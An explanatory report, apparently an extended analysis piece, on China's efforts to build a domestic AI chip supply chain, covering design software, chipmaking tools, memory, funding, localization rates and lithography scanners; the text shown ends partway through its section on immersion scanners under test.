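# China's investment in chipmaking equipment and AI chips, and its prospects for a hardware lead

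## What does it take to make an AI chip, and which parts does China lack?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialized for training and running artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, and their memory comes mostly from South Korea. Export controls by the United States and its allies keep the most advanced parts of this supply chain from China, which is trying to build the whole chain at home, from machines and factories to memory, chip designs and software. Huawei, better known abroad for phones and network equipment, leads this effort in chip design and holds stakes in 97 companies through its investment arm, according to *Semiconductors*, an industry profile by the Berlin research institute MERICS.

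Computing power, or compute, limits how large a model a developer can train. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed for training as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, performs at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that rate, one H100 would take about 4,800 years to train the model, and 20,000 would take about three months. A developer with a tenth as many chips has to wait ten times as long or train a smaller model. Compute matters just as much after training, because every running copy of a model occupies chips, so the number of chips limits how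 many copies can run at once.

Chips differ too much for a plain count to mean much, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the on-paper throughput of one H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, generally divides a chip's peak 8-bit throughput by the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at 1,000 trillion operations a second, is about half an H100-equivalent. The unit does not account for memory, networking or software, which also affect a chip's performance in practice.

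Total computing power is the number of chips produced times the average performance of each chip, and China is short on both. Epoch AI's model gives median estimates for 2026 of 1.5 million Huawei chips, averaging about 0.6 H100-equivalents each, and 5.9 million Nvidia chips, averaging about 3.9. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and they are about 6.5 times as powerful on average, so Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power. The comparison leaves out Cambricon and other Chinese designers, which are smaller than Huawei.

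Both shortfalls arise in the production chain. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, divides chip production into design, manufacturing, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging (CSET, 2021). An AI chip also needs memory and software. The table lists the steps in rough order.

| Step | What happens | Leading foreign firms | Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Programs turn a description of the chip into a layout | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Empyrean, Univista |
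| Chip design | Engineers decide what the chip computes and how | Nvidia | Huawei |
| Deposition, etching, polishing | Machines add, carve and flatten thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research | NAURA, AMEC, Piotech, Hwatsing |
| Lithography | A machine projects the circuit pattern with light | ASML | SMEE |
| Inspection | Machines measure the layers and look for defects | KLA | Skyverse |
| Fabrication | A factory runs all these machines as one process | TSMC | SMIC |
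| Memory | Stacked memory feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix | CXMT |
| Packaging | Processor and memory go into one unit | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| Chip software | Programs spread the work across the hardware | Nvidia (CUDA) | Huawei (CANN) |

### Design

Engineers first describe the chip's behavior in a specialized programming language. Design software then translates the description into logic gates, chosen from a catalog that suits a particular factory's process. Another program positions the gates and routes billions of wires between them, which takes two to three months and dozens of attempts. Further programs check that signals arrive on time, that power reaches every part, and that the layout follows the factory's rules, of which there are more than 25,000 at the 3 nm generation. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) estimates that the whole design process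 takes 12 to 24 months. About 65 percent of that time goes into verification, because an error that reaches the manufactured chip costs $50 million to $100 million for the most advanced designs and causes a delay of six to twelve months.

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market for chip design software. Kundojjala and colleagues put their combined share at over 85 percent, while TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, puts it at 74 percent for 2024. Part of the difference may be that the higher figure includes Ansys, a simulation company that Synopsys bought in 2025. In China, the three companies' share is above 80 percent, according to an EE Times China estimate cited by TrendForce.

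The Chinese vendors are much smaller. *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the chairman of Empyrean, one of the stronger vendors, that Chinese programs had only 2 percent of the world market. Univista covers the full sequence of checks on a digital chip, but TrendForce reported that Empyrean and its domestic rivals fall short in tools for gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the newest manufacturing processes. Chip designers also can't easily adopt Chinese programs one at a time, because changing an early tool means rerunning every later step, and factories require particular checking programs before they accept a design.

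### The factory

Chips start as quartz. Producers purify it into silicon, melt the silicon, form it into a cylinder called an ingot, and slice the ingot into thin disks called wafers. A factory then builds the chip on the wafer in layers, with transistors (tiny electronic switches) at the bottom and wiring above.

Each layer goes through much the same cycle. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching tool carves that pattern into the film below. Cleaning tools strip away the remaining coating, and polishing machines flatten the surface for the next layer. Inspection tools measure the result and look for defects. A wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times, so a factory needs all of these machines, and one that performs poorly spoils the work of the others.

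American firms lead in most types of chipmaking tools. In 2024 they had 61 percent of world sales of deposition tools and 59 percent of dry etching tools, while Chinese firms had 7 and 11 percent, according to CSET. Chinese suppliers do better in their own market. In 2025 they accounted for over 30 percent of Chinese factories' purchases of deposition tools, of etching and cleaning tools, and of polishing tools, according to Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026*. Their share was around 12 percent for inspection tools and less than 5 percent for lithography tools.

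Lithography is China's widest gap in chip manufacturing. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that use it. According to CSIS's *RAI Explainer*, each machine has over 100,000 parts and costs roughly $150 million. ASML has never shipped one to China. The best machines Chinese factories can buy are immersion DUV machines, which use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and a film of water that sharpens the image. ASML's Chinese counterpart, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), had reached 4 percent of the world market for i-line scanners by 2024, but these are used for much older kinds of chip. Later reports suggest progress but call for caution. SMEE claims that Chinese suppliers provide over 90 percent of the key components in its newest scanners, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography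 ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). A single unnamed source told Reuters that a state-owned company with teams from SMEE had begun producing immersion DUV machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

The scanner largely determines which process node a factory can reach. A node is a generation of manufacturing, with a name in nanometers such as 7 nm or 5 nm. A smaller number means denser transistors, but it no longer corresponds to any length that one could measure on the chip. Density is the more useful figure. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia's Rubin chips use, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimeter. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, fits 113 million, by Epoch AI's figures. In time, the lag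 looks like several years. MERICS puts it at roughly five, since TSMC pioneered a 7 nm process in 2018 and SMIC's 7 nm phone chip appeared in 2023. A later comparison is slightly kinder: SMIC's most advanced phone processor of late 2025 performed like a three-year-old flagship Android phone, in an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that appears in Lee (2026), in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

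TSMC and SMIC are both foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9 percent and SMIC third with 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). SMIC's rank is weak evidence of its ability to make AI chips, because foundry revenue includes the older and simpler chips that China already makes in large numbers.

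When the layers are complete, the factory tests the wafer and cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of patterned silicon. Some of them do not work. The share that do is the yield, and it depends heavily on size. If defects fall at random over the wafer, the yield is roughly

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an example: suppose that 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would. AI chips use large dies, so a factory that copes well enough with phone chips can still struggle with them. This probably explains why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950. On the defect density in the example, the change would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 percent, at the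 price of less silicon for arithmetic in each chip.

### Memory and packaging

The logic die, which does the arithmetic, sits idle when data reach it too slowly. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed beside the processor. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50 percent of world HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent. Popa (2026) cites these Counterpoint Research figures in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, along with a Reuters report on the main Chinese contender.

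China's contender in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which already has 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue. Two unnamed people told Reuters in October 2026 that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E, an advanced version of HBM, was usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, and that CXMT expected to start limited production within two months. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Epoch AI considers the HBM shortage the tightest limit on Huawei's production in 2026, ahead of any limit on making logic chips.

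Advanced packaging joins the logic and the memory. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring, which carries thousands of short connections between them. A scanner cannot print a die much larger than about 850 mm², so designers also use packaging to wire several dies together. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package. Yield matters here as well, because a bad joint can waste everything in the package.

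China is in a better position in packaging. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and according to CSET, four of the world's ten largest packaging and testing contractors by 2024 revenue are headquartered in China. But strength in packaging does not make up for a lack of the logic dies and memory that go inside the package. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, which Huawei designed, they found that the most difficult parts came from abroad. The logic dies were from TSMC in Taiwan, and the HBM was from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea.

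### Software and the data center

In a data center, thousands of packaged chips work together over fast networks. Each of Nvidia's current racks joins 72 chips into a scale-up domain, a group connected closely enough to act almost as one machine. Huawei's chips are individually weaker, but it builds larger domains, with 384 chips in its CloudMatrix system.

How much of a chip's on-paper performance a user gets depends on software, which divides a model among the chips and schedules the movement of data so that the processors stay busy. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as much text per chip with one program for running models as with another. Most AI developers learned their trade on Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018, and Epoch AI still considers it years behind. A count in H100-equivalents therefore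 probably understates Huawei's shortfall.

### A short chronology

- 2015: China publishes Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan for high-tech industries, including semiconductors.
- 2019: The Dutch government withholds the license ASML needs to ship EUV machines to China.
- May 2020: The United States bars foreign manufacturers from using American technology to supply Huawei, which costs Huawei its access to TSMC.
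- October 2022: The United States restricts advanced chips and chipmaking tools for the whole of China, where earlier rules had named particular companies.
- 2023: Huawei releases a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC made without EUV.
- December 2024: The United States restricts sales of HBM to China.

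## How much is China spending, and which chipmaking tools can it now make?

Factories in China bought $49.3 billion worth of chipmaking tools in 2025, more than factories in any other country. Most of the money went to foreign suppliers, but the Chinese government wants it to go to Chinese ones. Reports of China's chip spending often mix these purchases with subsidies, which a company keeps, and equity, which gives the investor shares. Adding the totals would count some of the money twice, because a factory can use state equity to buy its tools.

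### Subsidies, shares and purchases

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, buys shares in chip companies. It raised about 139 billion yuan for its first phase in 2014 and about 204 billion for its second in 2019. The third phase, which began in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), as much as the first two together. Six large state-owned banks put up about a third of the third-phase money. According to CSET, the fund's investments in toolmakers came mainly from the second phase.

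The third phase has been slow to invest its money. *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026), an essay by a critic of American export controls, says earlier corruption scandals made officials cautious. One investment it names is 450 million yuan in Piotech, a maker of deposition tools, which is about 0.1 percent of the fund's capital. A newer state fund, the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, is supposed to mobilize up to 1 trillion yuan over 15 to 20 years, but it covers artificial intelligence and other technologies as well as chips.

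Local governments also provide subsidies. Sun's *从“四连冠”看中国“芯”的攀登* (2026) describes how Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen help pay for trial production runs of new chips, reward research and support recruitment. Nobody seems to publish a reliable total for these programs. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites an estimate of $150 billion in public funding for the whole chip industry since 2014.

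Private capital also funds the industry. Investors disclosed over 600 billion yuan of equity investment in Chinese chip companies between 2021 and 2025, and more than 100 chip companies have listed on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology firms, according to Digital Economy (2026), a Chinese magazine. Some chipmakers can now pay for tools out of their own sales. The memory maker CXMT planned to raise about 29.5 billion yuan by listing its shares. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was 118.7 billion yuan, about seven times that of a year earlier. A worldwide memory shortage had pushed up prices.

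Figures for equipment purchases are the most reliable of these, because industry associations collect them from suppliers. The Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ, 2026) reports sales to China of $49.55 billion in 2024 and $49.31 billion in 2025. The global industry association SEMI had forecast a decline in 2025, but sales stayed flat. World sales rose 15 percent that year to $135.1 billion, so China's share fell from about 42 to 37 percent. In the first quarter of 2026, sales to China were $11 billion, 7 percent more than a year earlier, according to TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026*. These totals include tools for foreign-owned factories in China.

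The Chinese state also owns many of the companies that buy chipmaking tools, which gives it considerable influence over whose tools they choose. State-owned companies accounted for most of the leading foreign toolmakers' revenue from China in 2024, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP.

### A guaranteed customer

Besides money, a new toolmaker needs a factory where it can prove its machines, but chipmakers prefer tools already proven elsewhere because one poor machine spoils the work of the others. SMIC used to prefer American equipment and hardly gave Chinese suppliers a chance, a former Naura employee said in Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The American restrictions of 2023 left SMIC little choice but to try Chinese tools.

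The government has since added its own pressure to buy Chinese tools. Three people told Reuters that a company seeking approval to build or expand a factory must show, through its purchase tenders, that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, and one of the people said the eventual aim was 100 percent. The rule is not public, and China's industry ministry did not respond to Reuters. American Affairs gives a similar account, though perhaps from overlapping sources. Beijing also wants Chinese suppliers to provide 70 percent of the tools for mature processes by 2027, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026), citing another outlet.

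A milder policy has been published. The national five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 promises better support for the first use of new Chinese equipment, materials and software, according to excerpts in China Electronics News' *十五五”规划纲要中的半导体蓝图* (2026).

An assured customer is valuable partly because its factory gives the toolmaker data. A tool there processes wafers day and night, so engineers can see how its results drift as parts wear out, how many stray particles it sheds and how often it stops. They change the gas flow, the temperature or a component and check the next batch. A toolmaker's own laboratory can't run enough wafers to find the rarer faults.

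Memory factories have provided much of this practice. The flash memory maker YMTC lost access to American tools and servicing in 2022, and CXMT lost access to American tools in January 2025. Both came to rely on Naura and AMEC, which American Affairs credits with moving from copying foreign machines to improving their own. AMEC's chairman said in China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) that over 220 production lines now use more than 8,800 of the company's process chambers, the sealed compartments in which a tool treats wafers.

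However, officials relax the sourcing rule for advanced production lines, including those for AI chips, because Chinese tools are not yet fully available for them. The rule therefore guarantees demand mostly for tools that make older kinds of chip. American Affairs predicts that experience with memory chips will carry over to advanced logic chips. This is plausible for etching and deposition, but moving to advanced logic still requires separate tests on every layer.

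### What the toolmakers can make

A 28 nm logic production line uses about 120 types of equipment and a 14 nm line about 140, according to *Challenges and opportunities for semiconductor equipment facing 15th Five-Year Plan* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). About 30 percent of the types in a memory factory differ from those in a logic line. A company can therefore be strong in etching overall and still lack the etcher for a particular layer.

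**Etching.** To cut vertical walls, most advanced etchers turn a gas into plasma and use an electric field to drive its charged particles straight down through the openings in the resist, the light-sensitive coating. The leading Chinese makers are AMEC in Shanghai and Naura, a state-owned company in Beijing with the broadest range of tools in the country.

Naura and AMEC have both done well in etching tools for memory chips. Naura supplies etchers for flash memory with more than 300 layers, according to Reuters, which requires etching extremely deep, narrow holes. The evidence on advanced logic chips is less clear. Two people told Reuters in December 2025 that Naura was testing etchers on SMIC's 7 nm line after successful use at 14 nm. Two months later, TrendForce reported that Naura was mass-producing tools for 28 nm and that AMEC's 14 nm tools were still in verification at SMIC. The two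 reports may concern different machines. AMEC advertises etchers for 5 nm and beyond. The hardest remaining task is atomic layer etching, which removes material almost one layer of atoms at a time and is needed to make gate-all-around transistors.

**Deposition.** Chemical vapor deposition forms a film from gases that react on the wafer, and physical vapor deposition knocks atoms off a solid target and onto the wafer. Piotech specializes in the chemical method, while Naura makes tools for both. According to CSET, Naura's share of world sales of physical vapor deposition tools rose from 1 percent in 2019 to 10 percent in 2024.

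China is much weaker in atomic layer deposition. This method feeds two gases into the chamber in turn, and each reacts only with the surface the other has left. Each cycle adds at most about one layer of atoms, so the film is uniform inside deep trenches and around three-dimensional transistors. Ye and colleagues list four Chinese companies that make such tools, but CSET found that China had less than 1 percent of world sales in 2024 and that its share had not grown in five years.

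**Cleaning.** Cleaning tools use either liquids or plasma. ACM Research, an American-listed company that operates mainly through its Shanghai subsidiary, competes with Naura in this market. Analysts cited by Reuters estimate that China meets about half of its needs in cleaning and resist removal. In dry stripping, which removes resist with plasma, China ties with Japan for first place at 35 percent of global sales. This is a limited achievement, because the leading supplier is Mattson, an American company that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016, and the whole dry stripping market is worth only about $300 million a year, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching. The hard part of cleaning at advanced nodes is removing particles without damaging the tiny structures around them.

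**Polishing.** A polishing machine presses the wafer against a rotating pad with a chemical slurry. China's share of the world market for these machines rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, according to CSET, almost entirely because of Hwatsing, a company that Tsinghua University's holding company and the city of Tianjin founded in 2013. SMIC, YMTC and CXMT all use its tools. CSET considers polishing less complex than other steps, which probably explains part of the rapid growth. Polishing machines will have to adapt to future processes, which will use metals other than copper for some of the wiring.

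**Ion implantation.** An implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Ye and colleagues name one representative Chinese maker, Beijing Shuoke Zhongkexin, and Yole Group estimates that Chinese makers hold around 12 percent of their home market. High-energy implantation, which places atoms deep in the silicon, remains difficult. Treating three-dimensional transistors evenly also remains difficult, because a beam from one direction does not reach every side equally.

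**Metrology and inspection.** These tools have to find defects only nanometers wide on a 300 mm wafer, quickly enough not to hold up production. Skyverse and several smaller Chinese companies compete with KLA of the United States, but factories still depend on imports for the most advanced tools. The work can also take a long time to become profitable. Skyverse lost 95 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to *半导体设备企业三季报* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the industry's results.

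SiCarrier, a newer company with close ties to Huawei and the Shenzhen city government, claims to cover many of these steps. It presented about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025. Investors reportedly valued it at 65 billion yuan by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. American Affairs warns that nobody has verified SiCarrier's claims about its size, revenue or customers, and considers AMEC stronger in advanced etching and Naura in deposition.

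All of these companies need precision parts: power supplies that create the plasma, vacuum pumps, gas controllers, and electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place. Ye and colleagues judge that Chinese parts makers still fall short in precision and reliability. One exception is Naura, which developed chucks to replace worn ones in machines that the American company Lam Research could no longer service.

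### Photoresist and design software

Photoresist records the scanner's pattern. In resists for deep ultraviolet light, exposure releases an acid that makes the exposed areas soluble, and a developing liquid washes them away. A good resist has to react to little light, resolve fine detail and leave smooth edges, and improving one of these usually worsens another. Japanese companies dominate the advanced grades. Chinese suppliers face the same barrier as toolmakers, because a factory that changes its resist must also readjust exposure and etching. Photoresist is one of the priorities of the Big Fund's third phase.

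China is short of other domestically made materials. Leading Chinese executives named silicon wafers and electronic gases as bottlenecks in March 2026, Pan and Chen reported for Reuters. Chinese photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern inside the scanner, also lag. The supplier Qingyi describes its 28 nm masks as still under development.

China has more than 100 design software developers, according to TrendForce's *"China's ASML" by 2030?* (2026), but Empyrean's chairman estimates that together they hold only about 2 percent of the world market. Before a Shenzhen exhibition in October 2025, rumors spread that SiCarrier would reveal a major breakthrough, but it presented software for designing circuit boards, which American Affairs says fills no important gap in chip design. SiCarrier later added a more useful program that makes chips easier to test, which industry observers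 attribute to Huawei's chip design arm.

### Why the localization rates disagree

Sources count different things, so their estimates of how much of its chipmaking equipment China makes itself range from under a quarter to over a third. The estimates vary even more for individual types of tool.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yole Group | Chinese suppliers' share of the Chinese market in 2025, by type of tool | Over 30% in deposition, etching and cleaning, and polishing; about 12% in inspection; under 5% in lithography |
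| China's semiconductor industry association, in Tom's Hardware | Share of Chinese factories' purchases in 2025 | 35% overall; over 40% in etching and deposition; 25% in metrology; 18% in lithography |
| CSET | Share of world sales by value in 2024 | 11% in dry etching, 7% in deposition |
| Sourcing rule, in Reuters | Planned equipment for new capacity only | At least 50% |

An analyst at the Japanese firm Techno Systems Research puts the overall figure lower, at 20 to 30 percent, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to Financial News' *China Places Three Firms in Global Top 20 Semiconductor Equipment Makers* (2026).

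The association's rate for lithography is more than three times Yole Group's, possibly because the association measures share by the number of machines rather than their value. If factories bought five Chinese machines at $10 million each and twenty imported ones at $60 million each, the Chinese share would be 20 percent by number but only 4 percent by value. Most Chinese lithography tools are in fact simpler machines for packaging and older chips.

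A rate can also measure the share of tool types covered. In the late 2010s, SEMI China reported that Chinese companies had a proven version of 31.1 percent of the key types of chipmaking equipment, while new production lines used only 13 percent Chinese equipment. AMEC's target of covering 60 percent of high-end categories within five years also measures types of equipment, not how many machines it will sell.

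Around 30 percent seems the safest estimate of the Chinese toolmakers' share for 2025, because their total sales suggest that the association's 35 percent may be too high. Ye and colleagues put those sales at 85.3 billion yuan in 2024, or about $12 billion. If all of those tools had been sold in China, they would have made up about 24 percent of that year's purchases. A 35 percent share in 2025 would imply sales of about $17 billion and growth of nearly half in one year. That is possible, but Xinhua's *中 반도체 장비업계 상반기 순익 90% 이상 급증...기업별 실적은 희비* (2026) reports that 27 listed toolmakers grew by 31 percent in the first half of 2026.

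Even an accurate rate of this sort overstates China's independence, because it counts a Naura machine as fully Chinese wherever its pumps and power supplies were made.

### Growth, profits and duplication

Chinese toolmakers have risen in the global sales rankings. Naura ranked fifth in the world in 2025, AMEC 13th and the lithography company SMEE 20th, according to data from the Japanese research firm GlobalNet in Financial News. In 2022, Naura was the only Chinese company in the top 20, in eighth place. Its exact rank in 2025 is doubtful because fifth place would put it ahead of KLA, as Tom's Hardware notes. KLA reported revenue of about $12 billion for its 2025 fiscal year, while Naura took in only about $4 billion in the first nine months of 2025. GlobalNet probably counts something narrower than total revenue. Ye and colleagues cite a ranking for 2024 that puts KLA fifth and Naura sixth.

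Naura's growth then slowed. Its revenue rose 25 percent in the first half of 2026 (Li, *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth*, 2026), but only 1.3 percent in the third quarter. Over the first nine months its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 41.4 to 39.4 percent. Naura said this was because customers were still verifying several new tools, which raised the cost of improving parts, and because it had given discounts to bulk buyers (Securities Times, *订单规模扩大 半导体设备商业绩频报喜*, 2026). It also said that shortages of certain supplies had put pressure on deliveries.

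Weak demand does not seem to be the cause. ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary had orders worth 17.1 billion yuan in late September, 88 percent more than a year earlier, and AMEC's delivery schedule for its established products was full into the first half of 2027. Toolmakers record revenue only after a customer accepts the machine. Piotech needs three to six months to deliver an order, and verification then takes three months to two years, according to Zhang, so orders may not show up as revenue until much later. Li (2026) warns in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* that component shortages could lengthen this delay.

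Profits are a poor guide to how well the tools sell. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that nine of ten listed companies increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, by 13.9 to 49.1 percent. Margins mostly did not rise with revenue, and the two largest jumps in profit came largely from items unrelated to equipment. The pattern continued into the autumn. Piotech's net profit for the first nine months more than quadrupled to 2.4 billion yuan, but most of the increase came from gains on financial investments, which grew by 1.6 billion yuan. AMEC made about 950 million yuan by selling shares in Piotech, a competitor. Some of the improvement also came from the equipment business. Piotech's gross margin rose by 8.4 percentage points as new tools went into volume production, and AMEC's margin rose as well.

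The discounts point to an overcrowded market. According to Ye and colleagues, more than five Chinese companies compete in almost every field where China already makes its own equipment. They partly blame American controls, which block progress below 14 nm and so push companies to expand into one another's products. Stock market gains and local government support attract more newcomers, who hire away engineers and copy tools that a Chinese rival already sells. Ye and colleagues complain that companies are now replacing domestic products instead of foreign ones. Competition can lower prices and spur improvement, but when five companies each spend a small research budget on the same etcher, less money is left for atomic layer deposition or inspection.

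Some of the industry's most senior figures made a similar case in *Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), an article that drew wide attention in March 2026. They include a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and Empyrean. They described the Chinese chip industry as "small, fragmented and weak", and counted about 3,600 chip design companies and over 180 makers of chipmaking equipment. They also criticized poor industry statistics and a lack of tolerance for failed trials between suppliers and customers, which makes it hard for new tools to improve.

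They mainly proposed mergers, more focused investment and shared facilities where companies could test tools, materials and software on an advanced process. They also wanted a national effort to build a Chinese equivalent of ASML, which they described as an integrator of parts from 5,000 suppliers. Their modest goals for 2030 were a consolidated 28 nm process, stable 14 nm production and a trial 7 nm line using only Chinese equipment, according to heise's *Lithography systems*. The trial line would come 12 years after TSMC's first 7 nm process. The chairmen of Naura and Empyrean are not neutral, since their companies would probably gain from consolidation, but they also had little reason to belittle their own industry.

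Mergers will be hard to arrange. American Affairs predicts that the Big Fund will favor large companies that can buy smaller ones, but that local governments will resist deals that would impose losses on them or move control to another city. The state's support for Huawei also works against consolidation, because SiCarrier is developing etching and deposition tools that Naura and AMEC already sell.

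## What lithography machines has China built?

China sells scanners for older kinds of chips, is testing a handful of immersion DUV machines, and has built an EUV prototype that produces light but has not made a working chip. Sales figures and a government contract provide fairly good evidence about the scanners for older chips, but most of what outsiders know about the immersion and EUV machines comes from unnamed sources or the companies themselves.

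### How a scanner prints a pattern

In a DUV scanner, laser light passes through a photomask, and lenses project the mask's pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its original size. The machine exposes one rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time. It sweeps a narrow strip of light across the rectangle while the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, then moves to the next rectangle. A 300 mm wafer needs roughly 80 to 100 of these exposures for each layer.

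A simple formula gives the finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, so it equals the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. Fine patterns bend light to wide angles, and the lens must gather this light to reproduce the pattern. The factor k₁ depends on how well the mask, the illumination and the resist use the lens's resolving power, and it cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

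In air, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. Water between the lens and the wafer raises that limit, and immersion scanners reach 1.35. Typical values for the two kinds of machine give:

- Immersion DUV: 0.27 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 39 nm
- EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm

To print finer lines with an immersion machine, a factory has to use multipatterning, which forms one layer in several steps. News reports call the Chinese machines "28 nm" immersion scanners. The label refers to the 28 nm process node, whose tightest wiring has a half-pitch of about 45 nm. The formula shows that no immersion machine can print 28 nm lines in one exposure.

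Chipmakers also care about overlay, the error in aligning a new layer with the layers below, and throughput, the number of wafers a scanner processes in an hour. ASML's current flagship immersion machines handle 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, a machine has about 11 seconds for each wafer and makes about eight exposures a second, each of which must land within a few nanometers of its target.

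### SMEE's record

The Chinese state has backed lithography at SMEE since 2002, when it tasked the new company with building a dry 193 nm scanner, which works without water. SMEE fell well short, and a second national program took up the same goal in 2008, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The only scanners SMEE has sold steadily are i-line machines, which use 365 nm light. In the early 2010s, it also earned about $50 million from a KrF scanner, which uses 248 nm light, before dropping it for lack of interest.

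Tom's Hardware reports that SMEE's dry 193 nm scanner, the SSA600, was in mass production by May 2025, but AI Futures Project found no commercial sales since the 2011 prototype. Chinese factories had little reason to buy it while they could get machines from ASML. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics had checked the homegrown scanners and that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". Most of SMEE's machines went to packaging companies, which print much coarser patterns. In 2025, SMEE moved that business into a new firm, AMIES.

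The best document on SMEE's current abilities is a government contract of December 2025, worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million). According to Tom's Hardware, it specifies a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error of 15 nm. The scanner's model number, SSC800/10, had set off mistaken rumors that SMEE had finally sold a 28 nm immersion machine. An overlay error of 15 nm is tolerable for a 110 nm line, at about a seventh of its width, but it would be more than a third of the width of a 39 nm line.

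SMEE's immersion scanner, the SSA800, is known only from claims. A shareholder announced its success online in December 2023, but the post soon disappeared. At the SEMICON China trade fair in 2026, SMEE said its 28 nm immersion machine was in the last stage of customer validation, according to an online post that TrendForce cites in *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). In November 2026, SMEE said its newest front-end scanners were moving into volume production, DIGITIMES reported. But "front-end" covers every machine that patterns the chip itself, from i-line to immersion, so SMEE may have meant an older type.

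### The immersion scanners under test

The evidence is better for Yuliangsheng, a company founded in Shanghai in 2022. It is an affiliate of the toolmaker SiCarrier, and Huawei says that SiCarrier is not affiliated with Huawei. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025). Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines to factories by the end of that year, though there is no official confirmation.

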